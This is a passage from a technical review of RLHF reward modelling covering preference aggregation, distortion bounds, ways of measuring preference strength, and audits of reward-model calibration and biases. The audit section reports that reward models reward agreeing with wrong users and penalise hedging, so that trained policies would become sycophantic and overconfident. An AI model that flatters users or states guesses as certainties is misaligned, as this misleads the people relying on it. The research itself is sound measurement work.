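The loss can fall on people with an unusual need. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on the learned reward makes the chatbot mention it less. The information would help a few students greatly and inconvenience the others only slightly. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

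Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even when users disagree, the Borda order matches the order of average utilities if users' deviations from the average are independent between replies and have the same distribution for every reply, under a mild further condition. In the Pell Grant example, the distributions differ because opinions vary much more about that reply than about the others.

Combining data from annotators who were given different instructions has the same effect as combining data from different users. In Anthropic's dialogue data, some annotators were told to choose the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of replies to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful reply in 3.7 per cent of pairs, and one trained on both kinds of data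 did so in 25.1 per cent.

They then trained a model that gives each reply a distribution of scores instead of a single score, and judged replies by a very low quantile of that distribution. This reduced the share to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. The low quantile resembles the rule that favours the worst off, since a reply scores poorly if some annotators would strongly object to it.

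The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a separate score for each reply. Real reward models calculate all their scores from shared parameters, which can distort the ranking further. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that a reward model linear in fixed features of a reply can rank one reply below another even if every annotator prefers the first.

### How much average utility comparisons can lose

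A better method of fitting can't solve the whole problem, because comparisons don't determine which reply has the highest average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this ignorance can cost. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every reply, and prefers x to y with probability

σ(β × (u(x) − u(y))).

Here β is the sharpness of users' choices, not the weight of the KL penalty. A method's utility loss ratio is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data.

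In the opening example, a higher β makes choices sharper and the strength of the first user's preference harder to detect. At β = 1, the first user picks A 73 per cent of the time and each of the others picks B 60 per cent of the time. A wins 51 per cent of all comparisons, in agreement with the sum. At β = 4.6, the first user picks A 99 per cent of the time, each of the others picks B 86 per cent of the time, and B wins 58 per cent of comparisons. The first user already picks A almost every time, so the strength of that preference can add little more to A's share. B overtakes A at a β of about 2.

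Gölz and colleagues use this flattening to prove that some loss is unavoidable. Let β be 4.6 and let there be many replies. About 2.3 per cent of users value one special reply at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining users value the special reply at 0 and all the others at 0.01. Every pair of replies then splits the population evenly, so the data contain no clue to which reply is special. Its average utility is 0.023, while that of any other reply is 0.0098, so a method that can only guess will almost always lose a factor of 2.34. In general, if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below

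(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large.

A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves exactly this ratio without assigning scores to replies. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other permitted policy. Such a policy always exists, though it may have to choose at random between several replies. In the example with P, Q and R, this policy always gives P, because P beats both Q and R.

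The proof turns win rates into average utilities. Let U be a reply's average utility, let L = 1/4 be the slope of the logistic function at zero, and let ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β be its average slope between 0 and β. Then

P(x preferred to y) − 1/2 ≤ β × (L × U(x) − ℓ × U(y)).

Let x come from the Nash policy and y from the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left-hand side averages at least zero. The highest average utility is therefore at most L/ℓ (the ratio above) times the Nash policy's.

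Without a KL penalty or limit, standard reinforcement learning from human feedback picks the reply with the highest Borda count. This method's ratio is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the Nash ratio.

| Sharpness β | Chance of choosing a reply worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable ratio, achieved by Nash learning | Upper bound for the Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
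| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

With a limit on the KL divergence, the standard method can do far worse. Suppose β is 10 and there are three replies, X, Y and Z. One user in 5,000 values Y at 1 and the other replies at 0, while everyone else values X at 0.1, Y at 0 and Z at 1. Nearly all comparisons include Z. Y beats Z about 2.5 times in 10,000, compared with 2.2 for X, because the few users who like Y choose it almost every time, so Y gets a higher score than X.

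This error would be harmless if the policy could always give Z. But suppose the reference model gives X and Y equally often and Z almost never, and the KL limit lets the policy choose freely between X and Y but not give Z much more often. The policy then nearly always gives Y, which has an average utility of 0.0002, when it could have given X, which has an average utility of 0.1, 500 times as high. Nash learning also uses the direct comparison between X and Y, which X wins 73 per cent of the time, so its policy nearly always gives X.

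Gölz and colleagues prove that the standard method's worst ratio grows exponentially with β. If the two replies in a pair are not sampled independently, the ratio can be unbounded at any β. Nash learning's guarantee holds in both cases.

The example requires an extreme mismatch, in which X and Y each make up fewer than about one in 21,000 of the replies that annotators see, although the reference model gives little else. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that such mismatches cause the exponential loss. They study a version of the standard method that clips the reward. In a representative case, its ratio grows roughly as β × B, where B limits how far the logarithm of a reply's probability can differ between the preference data and the reference model. Without a mismatch, the ratio is proportional to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.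 Developers can therefore avoid the worst losses by collecting comparisons of replies from the reference model.

Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities are comparable between users, giving everyone the same β and the same range of utility. A user who is more consistent only because they read more carefully therefore counts as having stronger preferences, and no one could detect the mistake from the comparisons.

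The ratio also depends on where zero lies on the utility scale. Suppose we halve every utility in the example with the special reply, add 0.5, and double β. All utilities still lie between 0 and 1, and users make the same choices. But the best average utility is now 0.511 and the others are 0.505, so the ratio falls from 2.34 to 1.01. A large ratio can therefore mean either a serious loss or just that all the averages are close to zero.

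Richer data can reduce the loss. If each user compared the same replies many times, one could fit a separate curve for each user and average the utilities. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how much repetition this requires. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per user are enough to identify the mix of preferences in some simple models. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that response times can make it possible to recover the average preference even from anonymous users. All these methods still need an assumption that puts different users' utilities on the same scale.

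### Different policies for different groups

So far, every user has received the same policy, but a system with information about its users can treat them differently. In the example with P, Q and R, a system that could distinguish the two kinds of user could give P to the first three and Q to the other two, raising the average utility from 0.60 to 0.80. It also wouldn't need to compare utilities between the two groups, because the scale of one group's utilities wouldn't affect the other group's reply.

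Training separately for each group works if the groups don't overlap. But a user may be a nurse, a parent and a beginner at programming, and ten overlapping groups allow up to 1,024 combinations, most with very little data. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, solve this problem with a single policy that takes a user's group memberships as input. During training, their algorithm keeps a separate distribution over replies for each group. It combines the distributions for the current user's groups, then updates those distributions after the user's one comparison.

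With enough data, the policy achieves the ratio of about β/2 in every group at once, measured against the best single distribution over replies for that group. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite reply and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, that group's ratio approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the ratio does not improve in this way and the old lower bound still applies.

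Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison for each person and used held-out ratings to measure utility. In the group that fared worst, the average ratio was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Because the choices were simulated, the test can't show whether real choices reflect strength of preference as the model assumes. Using ratings to measure average utility also requires that different people's ratings be comparable.

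## What human judgements reveal about strength of preference

The gaps between scores matter for gambles, KL penalties and trade-offs against cost, and a reward model has to learn those gaps from human judgements. Most annotators only mark the better of two replies, and a single choice doesn't show whether the two were close. Developers can infer the gaps from how often people's choices conflict, or ask people for more information than which reply is better.

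### Learning from mistakes

An annotator's occasional mistakes carry information about the size of the reward gaps between options. Skalse and colleagues work out how much can be learned from them when an annotator compares stretches of an agent's path and judges every pair an unlimited number of times, with errors that follow a logistic curve of known steepness. If the stretches can have any length, including zero, the comparisons determine the reward of every possible step exactly. Comparing one step with no step at all fixes the zero point. If the annotator sees only complete paths, some potential-based shaping remains undetermined, but this doesn't change the optimal policy.

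Error-free comparisons reveal less, but in some environments they still determine the reward up to a multiplier, because comparing sums of rewards gives information about their relative sizes. In the earlier example, anyone who prefers the path with rewards of 2 and 2 to the one with 3 and 0 can't be adding up squared rewards. In other environments, error-free comparisons can't rule out any increasing transformation of the reward that keeps zero at zero. Single replies to a prompt involve no sums, so error-free choices between them reveal only their order.

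The size of the inferred gaps depends on the assumed form of the noise. Suppose annotators choose the better reply 73 per cent of the time in one pair and 99 per cent of the time in another. The second gap is 4.6 times the first under a logistic curve, but 3.8 times the first if the errors follow a normal distribution. An agent offered a gamble that gains the larger gap if it succeeds and loses the smaller one if it fails should therefore require an 18 per cent chance of success under the logistic curve and 21 per cent under the normal curve. The two curves are hard to tell apart. If annotators prefer B to A and C to B 73 per cent of the time each, the expected rate for C over A is 88 per cent under the logistic curve and 89 per cent under the normal curve. Distinguishing the two would take about 4,000 judgements of that pair.

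Real datasets usually contain one judgement per pair, and Whitfill and Slocum point out that a single judgement can't show how often people would repeat the choice. A reward model compensates by pooling pairs it represents similarly, so the reward gaps it learns also depend on which features it can detect. If it can't detect factual errors, it will treat choices based on them as random and assign those pairs small reward gaps, however serious the errors are.

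### When some choices are harder than others

Annotators are also less consistent on some prompts than on others. If a request is vague, for example, they have to guess what the user wanted. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, represent this by dividing the gap by a noise level q that depends on the prompt:

P(i preferred to j) = σ((r(i) − r(j)) / q).

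People choose the higher-reward response 73 per cent of the time when the reward gap is 2 and the noise q is 2, and also when both are 1, so their choices reveal only the gap divided by the noise. Bradley-Terry training assumes the same q for every prompt, so when q varies, it in effect multiplies the rewards on each prompt by a different number. This doesn't change which response best-of-N selects, but it does change the optimal policy when training uses a fixed KL penalty.

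If we know in advance how large a margin each comparison represents, in fixed units of reward, we can separate the gap from the noise. But Khorasani and colleagues show that this takes at least two comparisons on the same prompt, and most prompts in their data have only one. They therefore train a single network to predict q from features of the prompt, and use it in a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model on comparisons, using β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the score of reply y. On 800 test prompts, a separate reward model preferred the resulting 8-billion-parameter model to one trained with standard DPO 65 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent when q was constant. The gain doesn't show that the network learned the annotators' noise, since q may also reflect other errors in the models used to fit it.

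*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each reply both an average reward and a spread. Pairwise choices can't separate the two, so the paper adds two absolute judgements of how likely the reply is to clear a lower bar and a higher bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and the reply clears the lower one 84 per cent of the time and the higher one 50 per cent. If its reward is normally distributed, the average must be 1 and the standard deviation about 1. The bars set the unit of reward, so they have to mean the same thing on every prompt.

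Difficulty can also vary between pairs on the same prompt. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes choices that are hard because the replies are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. If one reply has a subtle security flaw, the votes may split almost evenly, and Bradley-Terry training would then give the flawed and sound replies nearly equal rewards.

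Varying attention can even put replies in the wrong order. In an example based on Xing's, replies A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent and B to C 88 per cent, because C's faults are easy to see beside B and hard to see beside A. If all pairs are equally common, Bradley-Terry scores rank the replies by average win rate. B's average is 64 per cent and A's is 60, so B gets the highest score even though the majority is right about every pair.

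More data can't solve the problem if attention can differ freely between pairs. Xing proves that any reward that agrees with the majority on every pair can then explain the choice frequencies, so they can establish only how replies rank, not how much better one is than another. Even when attention is known, halving it roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed to find out which of two similar replies is better.

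Xing looked for signs of this in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the replies of two language models. If one score per model explained the votes, the log-odds around any loop of models would add up to zero, apart from sampling error. In 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models, 4.2 per cent of the squared log-odds were circular, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce them, compared with 2.5 per cent expected by chance (p = 0.008). The excess is small, and attention is only one possible cause, because combining votes on different prompts and from different people can also produce it.

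### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum give a short proof that rankings of replies can't always identify the best available model. They consider two models, each better than the other on one prompt, and two developers who agree on the better reply to each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. The developers' rankings are identical, so an algorithm that uses only rankings picks the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them. In the earlier medical example, the rankings would be the same for a developer who cared more about style than about the dangerous error.

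Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers to choose the better of two replies and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, made more than 25,000 such judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's dialogue data. They reported that naming a price made each judgement take 6 to 10 per cent longer. The recorded value was 6.34 for a pair in which the worse reply was only a spreadsheet error message, and 0.13 for a pair in which the better reply was merely more formal and informative.

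The prices cluster more tightly around the centre than a logistic distribution and have thinner tails, which Whitfill and Slocum take as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. But that model predicts how choices vary when people judge the same pair repeatedly, not how gaps are distributed over different pairs, and each pair in the training data had only one labeller. A dataset full of close pairs would produce a narrow peak even if the logistic curve were exactly right.

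One model was trained on the prices and another on the choices alone. On held-out pairs, the squared error between score gaps and prices was 56 per cent lower for the model trained on prices. This comparison favours the price-trained model, because training on squared error pulls its predictions towards the average price when the price is hard to predict. A fairer test would first convert the choice-trained model's score gaps into prices with the best-fitting curve.

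The training experiments test more directly whether prices help. All three compare standard DPO with a version in which the difference in score between two replies must match the price. In the first, two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on prices favoured the preferred model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, and training on choices did so in 83 per cent. This is the study's best evidence that prices reflect what matters to people, although labellers may have decided which model they preferred by adding up the prices they had named.

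In the second experiment, a reward model replaced the labellers. Training on its exact reward gaps produced a 50 per cent higher average reward than training on its choices. This shows how useful accurate gaps would be, but the experiment did not test whether people can supply them.

The third experiment used the human prices to train a 7-billion-parameter model. Claude rated how important each difference was and classified it as substance or style.

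| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with held-out choices | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a test of chat ability | 3.8% | 5.9% |

One would expect this pattern if prices direct training towards important differences, but neither model matches held-out choices much more often than chance. The results also depend heavily on β, which was 0.1 here. At 0.01, agreement was 65 per cent with prices and 50 per cent without, and at 0.25 it was 34 per cent for both.

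The labellers never actually paid anything, so they may have exaggerated how much they would pay. Whitfill and Slocum cite research finding that stated and real payments do not differ greatly. If everyone exaggerated by the same factor, the best available model would not change, but exaggeration that grew with the stakes could change which model is best.

They also assume that utility is linear in money, which is reasonable for small sums and doubtful for large ones. Suppose a labeller has $100 and their utility is the natural logarithm of the money they have. This labeller would pay at most $9.52 for an improvement worth 0.1 units of utility and $63.21 for one worth 1. The payments for eight of the small improvements would add up to $76, more than the payment for the large one, although together the eight are worth only 0.8.

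Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's prices by their standard deviation to put the labellers on a common scale. This is harmless with a single labeller, but with five who each judge different pairs, it multiplies the gaps on different prompts by different numbers, which can change which model is best. For example, if one labeller received most of the dangerous replies, that labeller's high prices would shrink the most. More labellers per pair would help to detect such problems. Agreement between the five was about 67 per cent on a small shared set.

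### Grades of preference

Annotators can also grade their preferences with labels such as "slightly better" and "much better". The labels have an order but no fixed spacing, and earlier methods set the spacing by hand. *Beyond Binary Preferences* learns it from the data by ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. With seven labels, from "much worse" through "about equal" to "much better", there are six thresholds on the gap between the two scores. If a label covers the range from a to b and the gap is s, annotators choose that label with probability

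σ(b − s) − σ(a − s).

Suppose the positive thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. At a gap of 1, annotators call the reply "slightly better" 24 per cent of the time, "better" 26 per cent, "much better" 12 per cent, and equal or worse the remaining 38 per cent.

The labels may not determine the unit of the scores. If the model puts every training pair between the right thresholds, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always improves the fit. The method therefore penalizes large thresholds, and the developer chooses how strongly.

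The paper's most striking result, an 87 per cent fall in the average gap between the scores in wrongly ordered pairs, depends on the unit of the scores. On RewardBench, a set of test pairs, a Bradley-Terry model put 433 pairs in the wrong order and the ordinal model 282, a fall of 35 per cent that doesn't depend on the unit. The average gap in those pairs fell from 3.827 to 0.501, but dividing all the Bradley-Terry scores by 7.6 would reduce it just as much without correcting a single ranking. To compare the severity of errors, one would have to divide each model's errors by its typical gap.

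Predicting the labels gives better evidence. On 448 held-out pairs, the ordinal model chose the exact label 30 per cent of the time and came within one level 73 per cent of the time. Models trained with hand-set adjustments for strength, with thresholds learned only after training, chose the exact label at most 16 per cent of the time and came within one level at most 49 per cent of the time. Graded labels therefore contain information about strength that a model can learn, and adding thresholds to the other models after training did not recover it.

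The paper also tests what happens when training labels are wrong by one level. With every label moved, the average score on RewardBench was 84.6 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the original labels. However, labels were equally likely to move up or down, so the errors largely cancelled out, and RewardBench measures only how responses are ranked. We therefore can't tell from this test whether the reward gaps would stay accurate if annotators exaggerated on some kinds of prompt. The thresholds are the same for all prompts, so the method assumes that annotators mean the same thing by "much better" on every kind of prompt.

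### Response times

People tend to choose faster when their preference is strong, a pattern that *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) traces to research in psychology and neuroscience. In the usual model, a person's evidence drifts at a speed equal to the reward gap, with random fluctuations, until it reaches +1/2 or −1/2 and the person chooses. The probability of choosing the better reply is then exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. The average final position equals the gap multiplied by the average time, so

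gap = (P(better reply chosen) − 1/2) / average time.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses this model to show that choices and response times together give a signal linear in the reward. The table compares three kinds of data, using the thresholds from the example above.

| True gap | Better reply chosen | Labelled "much better" | Average time, relative to a tie |
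|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 12% | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% | 76% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 88% | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.9% | 20% |

As the gap grows from 5 to 10, choices barely change and the labels have little room left to rise, but the average response time halves. In practice, response time also depends on how easy a difference is to see. A reader may spot a spelling mistake at once but need a minute to notice a dangerous dose, so response times would make the spelling mistake look more important.

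*ResponseRank* (2025) points out that even with measures of preference strength, a poem's score can't be compared with a program's unless annotators compare poems with programs.

### The state of the rater

A person may judge differently when tired or distressed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a fraction f of judgements come from raters in this state, and the state raises the probability of preferring such a reply by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ.

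In one of the paper's illustrations, f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, so a 50 per cent preference for the supportive reply becomes 53 per cent. This adds 0.12 to the score gap and, with a KL penalty at β = 0.25, multiplies the policy's odds of giving that reply by 1.6. Collecting more judgements doesn't remove the shift, which is also harder to measure if raters share working conditions. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the judgements provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones.

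Such a shift is a feature bias, and it can reorder replies that are nearly tied. A supportive reply that 48 per cent of raters would otherwise prefer now wins with 51 per cent. Where the preference is clearer, the shift changes only the gap between the fitted scores, which grows from 0.85 to 0.99 when 70 per cent becomes 73. If tiredness instead only made people careless, so that a fifth of their judgements were random, 70 per cent would become 66 per cent, which narrows the gap but leaves the majority in place. Carelessness that affected some pairs more than others could still reorder the fitted scores, as in the example with varying attention.

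Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data from raters. The closest measurements come from *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), which followed three annotators as they labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. The increase was most consistent for two of the three annotators, and agreement fell most steeply in the later batches. This looks more like carelessness than a growing preference for one kind of reply.

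## What audits of reward models find

Auditors compare a trained reward model's scores with recorded judgements, because studies of annotators can't show what the model has learned from them. Most audits report accuracy, and some add a calibration error. The two measures detect different distortions, and there are some that neither detects.

### Accuracy and calibration error

Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred reply gets the higher score, stays the same under any monotone distortion.

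Expected calibration error (ECE) also uses the gaps, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into predicted probabilities of preference. The auditor sorts these predictions into bins, such as 50 to 60 per cent and 60 to 70 per cent, and finds the difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. *RewardUQ* (2026) counts every pair in both orders, so the result doesn't depend on which reply comes first.

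Suppose annotators choose between the replies A, B and C according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with true rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. They prefer B to A 65 per cent of the time, C to B 60 per cent and C to A 73 per cent. With many judgements of each pair and bins ten points wide, an audit of several reward models would find the following. (The last column is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual choice, counted as 1 or 0.)

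| Learned scores of A, B and C | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards: 0, 0.6, 1 | 66% | 0% | 0.222 |
| True rewards plus 5: 5, 5.6, 6 | 66% | 0% | 0.222 |
| Squared: 0, 0.36, 1 | 66% | 3.8% | 0.224 |
| Doubled: 0, 1.2, 2 | 66% | 12.1% | 0.237 |
| Bonus of 0.5 for B: 0, 1.1, 1 | 59% | 7.6% | 0.231 |
| Same score for all | 50% (ties count half) | 0% | 0.250 |

Even the true rewards reach only 66 per cent accuracy, because the annotators don't always agree. Squaring the rewards doesn't change the accuracy but raises the expected calibration error (ECE). Taking the square root of every score would undo this without changing any ranking. Doubling the rewards gives an ECE three times as large as squaring them does, but only squaring is harmful when choosing between gambles. The size of the ECE is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a distortion does.

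A low ECE can also be misleading. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes that a predictor that returns the same average for every input can get an ECE of zero, as in the last row. The Brier score detects such a predictor but barely changes under squaring. Errors can also cancel within a bin. Squaring makes one gap too small and another too large by nearly the same amount, so the ECE after squaring would be only 0.02 per cent with a single bin from 50 to 100 per cent.

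A common repair, Platt scaling, multiplies every gap by a fitted number and may add a constant before applying the logistic function. This corrects the doubled scores exactly but can't correct the squared ones. After squaring, the gap between B and C is larger than the gap between A and B, while the annotators' choices show the opposite. No increasing function of the gap can reverse that order, so the correction has to be applied to the scores before they are subtracted.

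### How well calibrated are recent models?

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of the Bradley-Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2. In the part of this benchmark that they used, each prompt has four replies, one of them correct. They converted the four scores into probabilities that each reply is the correct one, then compared these probabilities with the labels, using ten bins. (The formula in their appendix divides the raw scores, which can give impossible probabilities when some scores are negative, so the usual exponentials are presumably just missing from the page.)

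Better calibration correlated strongly but imperfectly with higher accuracy. The correlation was highest for the overall leaderboard score. Among the categories, it was highest for safety and for spotting off-topic replies, and lowest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that correctness comes in degrees in the first two categories, while a small slip can ruin a mathematical answer.

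Part of the correlation may result from how ECE is calculated. If a model's scores are so far apart that it is practically certain on every prompt, its ECE under this method is half its error rate, so an accuracy of 90 per cent gives an ECE of 5 per cent and an accuracy of 70 per cent gives 15 per cent.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports the average reward gap between preferred and rejected replies on RewardBench 2 for four recent reward models, which ranges from 2.8 to 20.2. A gap of 20.2 implies odds of about 600 million to one that the preferred reply is better, yet even the most accurate of the four models picks a wrong reply on about one prompt in ten. A developer who swapped one of these models for another and kept the same KL coefficient β could make the KL penalty seven times weaker relative to the reward.

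*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports both accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) for three models. Across the three, accuracy rises from 69.6 to 81.0 to 90.9 per cent as ECE falls from 26.7 to 10.6 to 5.2 per cent. The ECE here is for predictions of whether a reply is bad, normal or good, so it isn't directly comparable with an error in predicting preferences.

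In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) report one of the lowest ECEs, 2.76 per cent, compared with 8.81 per cent for an earlier model, ArmoRM. They trained a reward model on 186,000 replies from real conversations, graded in four levels by how the user reacted in the next message. They then fitted Platt scaling on half the pairs from the RM-Bench benchmark and measured the ECE on the other half. Because Platt scaling multiplies the reward gap between the two replies by a fitted number, this test can't reveal whether the rewards were on the wrong scale. A model with uninformative gaps could also do well, since the fitted constant alone could match the model's overall accuracy. Accuracy rose from 77 or 78 per cent to 87 per cent when they kept only the half of the pairs with the largest gaps, which is better evidence that the gaps are informative.

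Even perfect calibration on such benchmarks wouldn't show that the gaps in reward measure strength of preference. Each pair has one label, often for a right and a wrong answer, so the observed frequency is how often the higher-scoring reply is the one labelled better. A gap of 2 then means an 88 per cent chance that it is, but that reply might be slightly or vastly better than the other. Someone choosing between gambles needs to know how much better it is, and would have to compare the gaps with repeated choices, prices or grades from people.

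Accuracy and ECE on pairs can't detect a reward offset that varies from prompt to prompt, because both replies in a pair share it. Peng and colleagues therefore pooled 948 replies to different prompts and measured how often a reply that pleased its user outscored one that didn't. Their model did significantly better than models trained on pairs, which suggests that Bradley-Terry scores do shift between prompts. But the labels for the pooled replies came from the same procedure as their model's training data, which gave it an advantage.

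In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) call a reward model calibrated if a fraction s of the replies it scores s are good, which rules out such shifts. For uses such as safety filters, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends adding a layer that converts scores into calibrated probabilities. Fitting this layer requires judgements of individual replies.

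### Changing one feature at a time

Overall accuracy doesn't show why a reward model makes mistakes. Fein and colleagues looked for causes by changing one feature of a question or answer while keeping the answer's correctness the same. They tested four recent models, three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older DeBERTa-based model from OpenAssistant. Most of the tests used questions with known answers, from school mathematics to graduate-level subjects.

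| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agreement with a user who is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
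| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

The length test used a correct and an incorrect solution to each of many school mathematics problems, averaging 171 and 184 words. A language model then expanded each correct solution to an average of 477 words. The old model did no better than chance when the two solutions were about equally long, but it usually chose the correct one when the correct one was much longer. The four newer models lost between 7.5 and 25 points of accuracy when the correct solution was verbose. Their developers had tried to remove the preference for long replies and seem to have overcorrected. Some of the loss could be justified if the rewriting introduced mistakes.

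The hedging test added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the start of an answer. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On multiple-choice mathematics, the four newer models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge 94 to 99 per cent of the time, although a sensible reward would at least favour hedging when the answer is wrong. A policy trained on these scores would learn to state its guesses without hedging.

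Accuracy also depends on the position of the correct answer. Fein and colleagues put the correct option in each of the positions A to D and report deviations in accuracy of 2 to 28 per cent. Their detailed figures, which are standard deviations over the four positions, range from 0.8 to 27.7 points, depending on the model and the dataset. When the options formed an ordinary sentence, the old model was more accurate if the correct one came last, while the newer models were generally more accurate if it came first.

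One test for sycophancy took questions that each reward model had answered correctly and added a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the models chose it in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. When it was right, the newer models chose it in 84 to 99.6 per cent of cases and the old one in only 60 per cent. Without a suggestion, every model had scored 100 per cent on its questions, so some of the errors may come from the added sentence itself, whatever the user suggests.

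The last test checked whether the reward models favored the style of particular language models. For 4,800 replies, they calculated how probable each reply was under each of ten language models, compared with the other nine, and correlated this relative probability with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.37. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Unlike the other tests, this one didn't hold quality fixed, so part of the correlation could be because Qwen-like replies are better.

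### Removing a direction from the activations

Just before it produces a score, a reward model represents the reply as a long list of numbers, its activations. The score is usually a weighted sum of them. Fein and colleagues average the activations of verbose answers and of concise answers to the same questions, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for verbosity. They then replace the activations h of every reply with

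h − α(p·h)p,

where p·h is the amount of h that lies along p. With α = 1, the whole of that component disappears.

Suppose the activations are two numbers, quality and length, and the score is quality plus half of length. Reply A is (0, 0), B is (0.6, 1) and C is (1, 0), so the scores are 0, 1.1 and 1, as in the earlier example of a length bonus. The direction (0, 1) represents length alone, and removing it leaves scores of 0, 0.6 and 1, which are the true rewards. But if the long examples used to find the direction were also better than the short ones, the direction found might be (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction gives scores of 0, −0.06 and 0.4, which puts the decent reply B below the useless reply A.

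The correction worked well for length and hedging. When the correct solution was verbose, the four newer models lost an average of 4.5 points of accuracy, down from about 15 before the correction. The old model's accuracy on verbose solutions fell from 83.7 to 46.6 per cent, so its apparent skill had come from length. The average loss from hedging almost disappeared. Position bias shrank for some models and hardly changed for others.

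Sycophancy was hard to correct. On one group of questions, the correction cut the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B gave in to users who were wrong from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent, but it also cut the rate at which the model accepted that it was wrong when users were right from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. Fein and colleagues found that a simple classifier could not cleanly separate deserved from undeserved agreement in the activations of any of the five models. A direction for agreement in general includes both kinds, so removing it also removes deserved agreement.

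They also class sensitivity to style as resistant, because style is hard to separate from content and varies with the prompt. The evidence for this is weaker. After they removed one direction, a classifier's score for detecting style fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, where 0.5 is chance. The score for detecting length fell about as close to chance.

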